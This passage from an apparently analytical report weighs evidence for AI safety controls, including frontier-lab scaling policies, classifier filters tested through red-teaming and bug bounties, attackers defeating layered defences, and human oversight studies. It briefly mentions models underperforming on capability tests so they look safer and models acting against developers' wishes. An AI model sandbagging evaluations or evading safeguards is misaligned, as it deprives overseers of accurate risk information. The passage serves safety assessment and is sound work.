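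*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial of phishing training with more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking a link in a simulated phishing email. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The wording of the email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others more than 30%.

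Part of the explanation is that few people took in the lesson. Only staff who clicked saw any training, and in a typical round that was about 10%. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later fake, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with. The researchers also looked at the yearly security course that all employees must take. They found no link between how recently someone had taken it and whether that person clicked, though nobody had randomised its timing.

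Earlier research had mostly looked favourable. Many studies took place in laboratories and measured quiz scores or how well people sorted real messages from fake ones. In some workplace studies, click rates fell over time, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so the fall may have happened because the later emails were less convincing. Employees also tend to say they like the exercises. Someone who judged the training by expert advice, custom, surrogate outcomes or user satisfaction would have had reason to require it.

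Ho and colleagues judge that the small benefit of training in its present form is unlikely to be worth the time and money. Supporters can reply that better lessons would do more, which may be true and could be tested in another trial. The researchers also used clicks as a surrogate for breaches and didn't count actual breaches.

Analogies can count against a control as well as for it. A rule that clinicians must take a course on spotting bad AI advice would, like the training in the San Diego trial, depend on a busy person remembering a brief lesson when one dangerous message turns up among many harmless ones. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a web page would be enough, but it has less bearing on supervised practice with real cases.

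### Safety cases

Developers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence might be a test in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. The argument has to explain why that result would hold outside the test, for instance because the test tasks were easier than a real attack and the testers had tried hard to draw out everything the model could do.

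People want to use safety cases for AI because nobody can yet write a fixed list of tests that would show a frontier model to be safe. In a safety case, the developer may choose the evidence but has to explain why it is sufficient, and a regulator can challenge each step.

Researchers know little about how many accidents safety cases have prevented. Major accidents are rare, so a change in their rate is hard to detect. An industry may also tighten other rules when it adopts safety cases, so a fall in accidents would have several possible causes. Long use in nuclear power and aviation shows that engineers can write safety cases and regulators can work with them. To show that safety cases also reduced accidents in those industries, someone would have to compare similar plants or operators with and without them.

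The second step is also in doubt. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases work for systems that engineers build to a precise specification, with failures they can list in advance and a design that stays fixed between certifications. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A public agency may also build its service on a company's model, and the company can then update the model without notice, which leaves the agency's safety case out of date.

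There is often no right answer to test against either. The paper's worked example is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. The developer might argue that the system makes no worse decisions than human evaluators, but perhaps no one has ever established how good the evaluators' decisions were.

Lee and colleagues take these problems as reasons to adapt safety cases rather than drop them. They propose reusable templates and a continuous link between the claims and the latest test results, so that the argument changes when the model does. Defenders can also say that a safety case is meant to set out the evidence for the controls that prevent accidents, rather than to prevent accidents directly. A developer who has to write one may notice that some of that evidence is missing.

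That seems a fair defence, and it means a safety case needs less proof of its own than an expensive control does. It also means a safety case is no stronger than the evidence in it. The developer writes it to show that its own product is safe, and a well-organised document can make weak evidence look better. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the format helps by planting several flaws in a body of evidence, giving it to some reviewers as a safety case and to others as an ordinary report, and counting how many flaws each group finds.

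### Where AI differs

Many analogies to other industries are weaker because AI changes so quickly. In the Veterans Administration, deaths began to fall only after three months of the checklist programme, and the phishing trial took eight months. By the end of an eight-month trial of an AI filter, the company may have replaced both the filter and the model. This is less of a problem for controls that act on institutions, since an auditor's reasons to please a paying client, for example, will be much the same next year.

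Intelligent adversaries are a more serious problem. If a surgical precaution prevents 95% of infections this month, it will probably prevent about 95% next month. A filter that stops 95% of harmful requests gives much less protection against a person who can keep trying. If each of 50 attempts has an independent 5% chance of getting through, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will.

Adversaries also undermine the argument for several layers of protection, which AI developers borrow from aviation and nuclear power. If three layers each fail once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, all three will fail once in a million times. But an attacker will look for a trick that defeats all three. If one attack in 200 uses such a trick, the combined failure rate is at least one in 200, which is 5,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Extra layers may still help,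 but the developer has to test them together, against people trying to get past all of them.

AI also has few recorded failures of the kind that frontier frameworks are mainly meant to prevent. In the three months before Ontario's hospitals adopted the surgical checklist, nearly 800 patients died after surgery, enough for researchers to rule out that the checklist halved deaths. No one has a comparable count of catastrophes caused by AI. The comparison with surgery is much closer for everyday harms, such as injuries from bad AI advice, which hospitals could count if somebody recorded them.

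*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that established safety standards start from a product's intended use. A general-purpose language model has no single intended use, since people use the same model to draft contracts, summarise medical records and repair software. A control that works in one use may do nothing in another. Evidence from older industries therefore applies better to a narrow product, such as a tool that reads chest scans, than to the general-purpose model it is built on.

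### Company frameworks and risk standards

Borrowing a way of managing risk is less demanding than borrowing a particular control. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000.

The company frameworks are more specific about AI. They name the dangers they cover and set capability thresholds. Some also provide for incident reports or for outside testers to attack the safeguards, which general risk standards seldom mention. But the frameworks often don't explain what they mean by risk, why they set a threshold where they did, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain biology test without estimating how much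 more likely an attack becomes at that point.

The standards include this kind of reasoning. Organisations that follow them should justify their criteria, link their test results to risk and check whether their existing controls are adequate. But the standards are abstract and slow to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and most of its AI standards were written for systems with one narrow task.

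Ziosi and colleagues describe the standards as "validated through decades of application in high-stakes sectors". But as with ISO 14971, long use doesn't show that a standard prevents accidents. The later Oxford paper adds that scientists have reached no stable consensus on how to manage frontier risks, and that some emerging company practices may undermine established risk management. Writing those practices into an international standard would make them more official without adding evidence that they work.

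Requirements to give reasons carry over most easily, because they don't depend on any resemblance between a language model and a reactor. Whatever the technology, a company can say what baseline it uses, why it chose a threshold, and how much risk remains after its safeguards. But ISO 31000 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company can't get these answers from it.

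## How do frontier AI companies justify their safeguards?

No outside standard defines how much risk is acceptable for the most capable AI models, so the companies that build them write their own frameworks. These consist largely of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or trains a stronger one. The framework describes that ability, called the capability threshold, and the company tests whether a model has it.

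One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Once the company can no longer make a good case that a model lacks this ability, it adds filters that block dangerous answers. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters.

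Evidence for the threshold is different from evidence for the safeguard. A biology test may show that a model knows enough to be dangerous, but it can't show that a filter works. Even a filter that works perfectly doesn't show that the model could have helped anyone build a weapon. A company also needs to know how strong its safeguards have to be for a given level of ability.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to build a weapon with a model's help, and that each has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding. There would be one attack a century on average. If the company will accept one attack in a thousand years, its filters have to stop 90% of the attempts. But if each person's chance is one in 10,000, there would be an attack every decade, and the filters would have to stop 99%. Filters that stop 95% are therefore adequate only if the chance is closer to one in 100,000, and testing the filters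 more thoroughly won't show whether it is.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above for later, when the company expected to know more about the models that would need them. The policy also made a broad promise, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

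In October 2024, Anthropic revised its safety framework to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The first version had relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold margin in scale between the tested models and the threshold. Anthropic dropped the preset tests because they might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. It dropped the fixed margin because the science of evaluation couldn't support such precise predictions.

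Anthropic (2026) also lists in its log of updates where it fell short in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, which hardly matters. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, which is more serious because a model that underperforms on a test looks safer than it is. The company judged the risk from this to be low.

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people getting unguarded answers, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This claim about how much of the harm a control addresses is plausible, but Anthropic supported it with an argument and no estimate.

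The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

Later versions replaced that threshold with a more distant one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the threshold is crossed if models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

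Anthropic has had to clarify the second condition twice since February. In July it decided that the condition would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Its reason was that it is looking for self-reinforcing progress, so the condition would be unmet even though research would be much slower without AI. This choice is defensible, and it shows how much a threshold's meaning can depend on decisions made years after a company promises to respect it.

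### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) explained Version 3.0 with an unusually frank review of what had gone wrong. The company had expected that once a model crossed a threshold, it would publish the evidence, and governments and competitors would agree about the risk and act. Instead, Anthropic's models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them.

Biological risk was the main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The trial of 153 novices whose results forecasters tried to predict has the same limitation, since it tested models from mid-2025.

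Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by adding the safeguards anyway. This decision about the burden of proof makes sense when a safeguard is manageable, as the ASL-3 measures turned out to be, but it is much harder to apply to a safeguard that might stop the company from operating. Being unable to rule out a risk may be enough to justify a filter, but few competitors or governments would accept it as a reason to halt development, and Anthropic admits that its uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders.

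Security posed another problem. RAND, a research organisation, has defined security levels for protecting model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND describes SL5 as "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it would require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily. It decided that this would defeat the purpose, and instead separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

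| Threshold in Version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same for well-funded teams, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
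| Automating research | Security research, central records of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review | The same for state-backed teams and company insiders, plus an argument that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's policy no longer recommends a list of specific controls for future models, because the company found such lists too rigid. It now calls for a "strong argument", which resembles a safety case. The difficulty is then deciding what makes an argument strong. The policy acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and it suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether the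 company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

### Was the change an improvement?

Williams and Freund, researchers who published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* with the AI governance institute GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably after closer study. Their greatest concern was that Anthropic no longer implied it would pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have publicly embarrassed Anthropic under the old policy, but the new one allows it to report that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, with an explanation. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding new transparency.

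People who had taken the pause as binding lost trust in Anthropic. Williams and Freund point out that the promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless and clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But they write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and didn't correct people who believed it.

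They defend the new policy partly on grounds of honesty. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and that openly dropping the promise is better than keeping it and later arguing that the exception applied. The company didn't remove any existing safeguards. It also agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals against which it grades its own progress.

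The old policy could also distort the evidence. If Anthropic declared a threshold crossed, it might have to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so it had a reason to find that the threshold hadn't been crossed. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar incentive when the plants they inspected paid their fees. Anthropic has dealt with this by reducing what it must do when a threshold is crossed. That should make it easier to report a high risk honestly, but such a report will lead to less action.

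Having someone outside the company judge the evidence would remove the bias and keep the consequences. The new policy requires outside review in only two cases: when a report covers models past the automated research threshold and omits information readers need to assess the risk, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for it. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations do this work and that it is already running pilots. Williams and Freund answer that a firm promise to hire such reviewers would encourage people to set up these organisations.

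One of Anthropic's new commitments does depend on evidence that a control works. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces risk significantly more than its own, at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match that safeguard. Such evidence will be hard to get because companies seldom publish enough about their safeguards for anyone to compare them.

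### Filters against biological misuse

Anthropic describes its filters as the safeguard that has most clearly succeeded. They are separate AI models, called classifiers, that check users' messages and the main model's output and block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The company says it developed them to comply with its own policy, so the "if-then" commitment seems to have changed what the company did, although similar filters might have appeared later without it.

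A filter runs automatically on every conversation it covers, so compliance is less of a problem here than with clinicians who have to review AI advice. Anthropic exempts some trusted users, such as those whose legitimate work the filters would otherwise block, so vetting those users is part of the control. The filter itself should be judged by how often it stops someone who would otherwise have received serious help.

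Anthropic requires its filters to be at least as robust as the first ones it introduced, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It checks them through red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards, and through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It also gathers information about what real attackers are doing. The February announcement describes the filters as increasingly accurate but gives no error rate.

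All of these checks use surrogate outcomes, such as the share of test requests that a filter blocks or how hard it is for testers to find a weakness. These are sensible measures, since waiting to count attacks would be neither ethical nor practical, but blocking an answer doesn't necessarily prevent an injury. The person might find the information elsewhere, perhaps from another company's model, or might have failed in the laboratory even with the answer. The earlier ASL-3 standard accounted for this because it depended on whether people could consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". A filter can therefore pass or fail that standard because of what other companies release, even if the filter hasn't changed.

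A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a filter has a weakness that one person in a thousand would find. If 300 testers look for it independently, there is about a 74% chance that all of them will miss it. If 5,000 equally skilled people then try to misuse the model, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Bug bounties help by adding testers with different ideas. Anthropic hopes to build a team, probably relying heavily on automation, that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. That would make its tests more demanding, but the company would still have to estimate how its testers compare with real attackers.

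The filters also sometimes block legitimate questions from researchers and students. If effectiveness were measured only by counting blocked requests, a filter that blocked every question about biology would score well. It is more useful to compare the dangerous requests a filter stops with the harmless ones it blocks at the same setting.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind count as proof

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of company frameworks. It assesses the 12 companies that had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

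Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards against misuse should resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use, and limit some abilities to users the company has vetted. OpenAI lists ways to test whether these safeguards work, but describes them as potential assessments and doesn't commit to running them. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept, so even a perfect measurement of how well a safeguard works couldn't show whether it was sufficient.

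Google DeepMind's framework is stronger on security. It matches its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, with RAND security levels and gives reasons, including that stealing a very capable model could help an attacker develop still more powerful ones. This is a good argument for protecting such a model well, but to show that a particular RAND level is enough, the company would also need evidence of how often that level stops the attackers it has in mind. For misuse, the framework lists measures that its safeguards "may include" and describes an internal process for judging how well they work.

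Both companies therefore describe what a safeguard should do, but neither specifies a result that would count as failure. Stelling and colleagues suggest setting a threshold, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, but no company in their assessment had done so. The success rate depends on which attacks the testers try, but a company could at least publish the test alongside the threshold.

Safeguards against models that might act against their developers' wishes are even harder to justify. OpenAI lists five properties that would provide assurance, such as a model being unable to carry out the relevant tasks on its own. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for such models exploratory and sets no criteria for acceptable risk for them. This is more candid than making up a number, but it leaves the safeguards without a standard to meet.

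### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention it and 100% if the framework met the highest possible standard. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another for governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

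Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The three companies discussed here scored low on justifying their safeguards, even where their thresholds were fairly clear.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 34% | 33% | 20% |
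| Description of capability thresholds | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Proof that security measures are sufficient | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The highest score on the last of these criteria was 25%. Amazon scored higher on security, at 50%, because it verifies some of its measures with formal methods, which are mathematical checks of a system's design. These checks suit a system that either grants or refuses access, but they are much harder to apply to a filter that has to recognise dangerous ideas in ordinary language.

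The scores are based on published documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains them. A draft of xAI's framework had also set specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published the month after the model's release, omitted those thresholds. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but these fines are unlikely to apply to thresholds the developer has removed.

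The ranking also depends on what the researchers chose to reward. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind in this ranking, 21% to 20%, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind ahead, 20% to 5%, because it covered much more than the companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They disclose this and publish their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

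A deeper limitation is that the criteria rest on the same kinds of support as the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and note that many also match practices that experts endorsed in the survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between the median and the best practices could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Nobody has tested that assumption, but researchers could do so by checking whether higher-scoring companies' safeguards hold up better when independent testers attack them.

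Anthropic's score is for Version 2.2. Since the method gives more credit for firm promises than for intentions, the 2026 rewrite would probably lose points for dropping the pause commitment and gain some for its public reports. There are still gaps in the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which reviews research for governments, likewise found it uncertain how well safeguards work under real conditions.

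### A delay with a modelled effect

In late 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, a much blunter control than a filter. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), it would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

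He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That measures how far the delay set Anthropic back against its competitors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated one benefit of the delay: how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The median answer was two to three days, or about one-twentieth of the six weeks. Lifland thinks that median is slightly too low.

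The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI progress could speed up as AI systems do more of the research that improves them. The modellers compare when AI systems would gain certain abilities with and without a control. Nobody could observe both outcomes, since Anthropic can't both delay a training run and start it on time.

The result is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. Its staff and AI systems can keep improving their methods during the delay, so a run that starts in January may nearly catch up to where a November run would have been. If the control had stopped research too, the six-week delay would have had a much larger effect.

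The same group modelled another control and found larger effects. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that applying the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. They explain that the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

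The two estimates roughly agree, but both come from the AI Futures Project's own modelling, so they are not independent evidence. If the model overstates how quickly AI speeds up research, both will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland describes the waiting-period estimates as highly uncertain, with medians taken from wide distributions. No data exist yet from a period in which AI automated its own development, so modellers can't check these results against observations.

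The arrival date of dangerous capabilities is itself a surrogate outcome. Three extra days would do little good if nobody used them. A delay could also prevent harm without postponing those capabilities if it made the model harder to steal. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, but the estimate of two to three days doesn't include those benefits. It also doesn't show whether other companies will copy the delay or use it to catch up.

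Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time would be enough. Amodei has argued that one or two extra years before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement, so either two days or six weeks would contribute little.

Anthropic could partly measure whether the delay served its purpose by hiring the same outside team to try to reach its model weights in November and again in January, and publishing how far the team got each time. Some of any improvement might have happened without the delay, because the security staff would have kept working anyway. To estimate the delay's contribution, the company would have to record which changes it had already planned to finish before January and which it made only because training had stopped.

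## Do human oversight and explanations prevent the errors they are required for?

The most familiar AI control is a person who watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. FUTURE-AI's panel endorsed human oversight without specifying the mechanism. The European Union has made oversight a legal requirement.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act's *Article 14* applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers have to be able to:

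- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

For systems that recognise people at a distance, such as by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities. Deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, have their own duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

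Under the same article, the purpose of oversight is "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", so it is fair to judge the requirement by its results. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

These duties will start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

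### The Commission's own experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest test of this kind of oversight, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The centre first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes and also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

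The researchers used the results to train small models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, while the "fair" model used neither.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see the fair AI's grades and 477 to see the generic AI's. Recruiters earned 4 units for every sum solved by one of the applicants they chose, and lenders received what one of their chosen applicants had paid back, so both groups had a reason to choose well.

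| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | A woman beat a similar man about 54% of the time | No gender bias | Bias against women |
| Nationality | An Italian beat a similar German about 47% of the time (not statistically significant) | No clear change | Italians chosen less often |
| Average sums solved by the recruiters' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| The same, had recruiters followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

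Gaudeul and colleagues show the changes in bias under each AI in charts without giving the numbers, and their accounts of the gender result don't quite match. The full report's summary says that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but a later chapter says that both AIs reduced gender discrimination, because the professionals had initially favoured women. The switch to favouring men was clearest among male professionals, so the bias against women across the whole group was probably modest.

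The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they hardly followed either. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were as far apart as possible, people picked the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* therefore attributes this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. German professionals, for example, remained biased against Italians even when the fair AI ignored nationality.

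This is a problem for the Act's emphasis on awareness. The researchers had warned people in the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but these people later rated their AI just as fair as the other group rated theirs. People's own accounts of how much they had relied on the AI were also unrelated to how much they actually had, so an employer can't find out whether oversight works by asking the overseers.

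The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone. That comparison matters most for Article 14, because a rule requiring oversight replaces an AI that decides alone with one that a person can overrule. The generic AI gave gender high importance, so on its own it would almost certainly have chosen far more men than the professionals did. The professionals mostly ignored the AI, which removed much of its bias and most of its accuracy. The finding that oversight "does not prevent discrimination" is correct, but oversight may still have reduced discrimination.

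Participants were also paid for accuracy, not fairness, and would have earned the most by following the generic AI. That advantage is probably exaggerated, since the models had been trained on the same applicants they graded. In later interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They might behave differently if their employer rewarded fair choices.

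The experiment also leaves out much of what the Act means by oversight. The researchers tested one arrangement, in which a single person sees the advice and then decides. They didn't test a second reviewer, regular checks on the pattern of decisions, or the power to switch the system off. The task was unlike real recruitment, since participants chose between two lists of six characteristics to find someone good at arithmetic. The advice came from small 2023 models with simple grades, which are clearly different from current language models.

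### Recruiters who follow and recruiters who correct

People followed advice much more closely in an American experiment that simulated language-model recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs. Each list had five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. HR Dive reports that people with a moderately biased AI matched its preferences, and that people with a severely biased one were only slightly less biased than it was. Participants followed the AI's racial preference up to 90% of the time.

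Distrusting the AI gave participants limited protection against its bias. Some who thought the AI was poor or unimportant still shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points when its bias was severe, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

The gap between 55% and 90% is too large to be due to chance, and differences in study design may explain it. In the American study, four of the five candidates were qualified, so a participant with no strong view lost nothing by accepting the AI's favourites. The European professionals had their own preferences about age, income and education, and money depended on the result. If that explanation is right, overseers are most likely to pass on an AI's bias when candidates are closely matched, which is also when discrimination is hardest to spot in a single decision.

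These findings matter because employers already rely on human review. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without it.

The best evidence that oversight can help comes from real recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports on 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, software recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could review this list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list and only search. The researchers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, so 1 means equal treatment and a lower number means women were at a disadvantage.

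Contacting the software's top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of 0.699. Recruiters who skipped the software's list reached 0.813, and those who checked it reached 0.854. Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining recruiters with the software is fairest. But recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the difference between these two groups may come from the kinds of job they were filling.

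Another of their comparisons avoids this problem because it uses the same jobs throughout. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters checked the list, the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the people whom recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854. The recruiters' work must account for the difference. Part of it came from choosing among the recommended candidates (0.791), and more came from the searches that followed (0.876).

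Jobindex's recruiters had advantages that an overseer with an "approve" button lacks. They could look for people the software had missed, they contacted about 23 candidates per job instead of choosing one, and the portal hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from them. A company would have to copy those conditions to get the same result, but a rule that requires only "human oversight" doesn't oblige it to.

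### Doctors and wrong answers

Medicine has the clearest measurements of automation bias, because someone can usually establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

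Pathologists did far better in a trial of software for diagnosing lung tissue, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). They read cases with and without the software, which showed them a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120 (10%), a pathologist who had been right without the software adopted its mistake. The share would be higher if it excluded cases that pathologists also got wrong without the software.

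These results differ enormously, even though both describe the same control, a specialist checking a machine's reading of an image. The radiologists used a fake product that was wrong in 30% of the later cases, whereas the pathologists used a real one that was wrong in about 2%. Neither result can stand for human review in general, so a hospital would have to measure how its own reviewers perform with its own software.

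A reviewer who catches most errors can still make things worse. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and that a reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors but also overturns a share *w* of the correct answers. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

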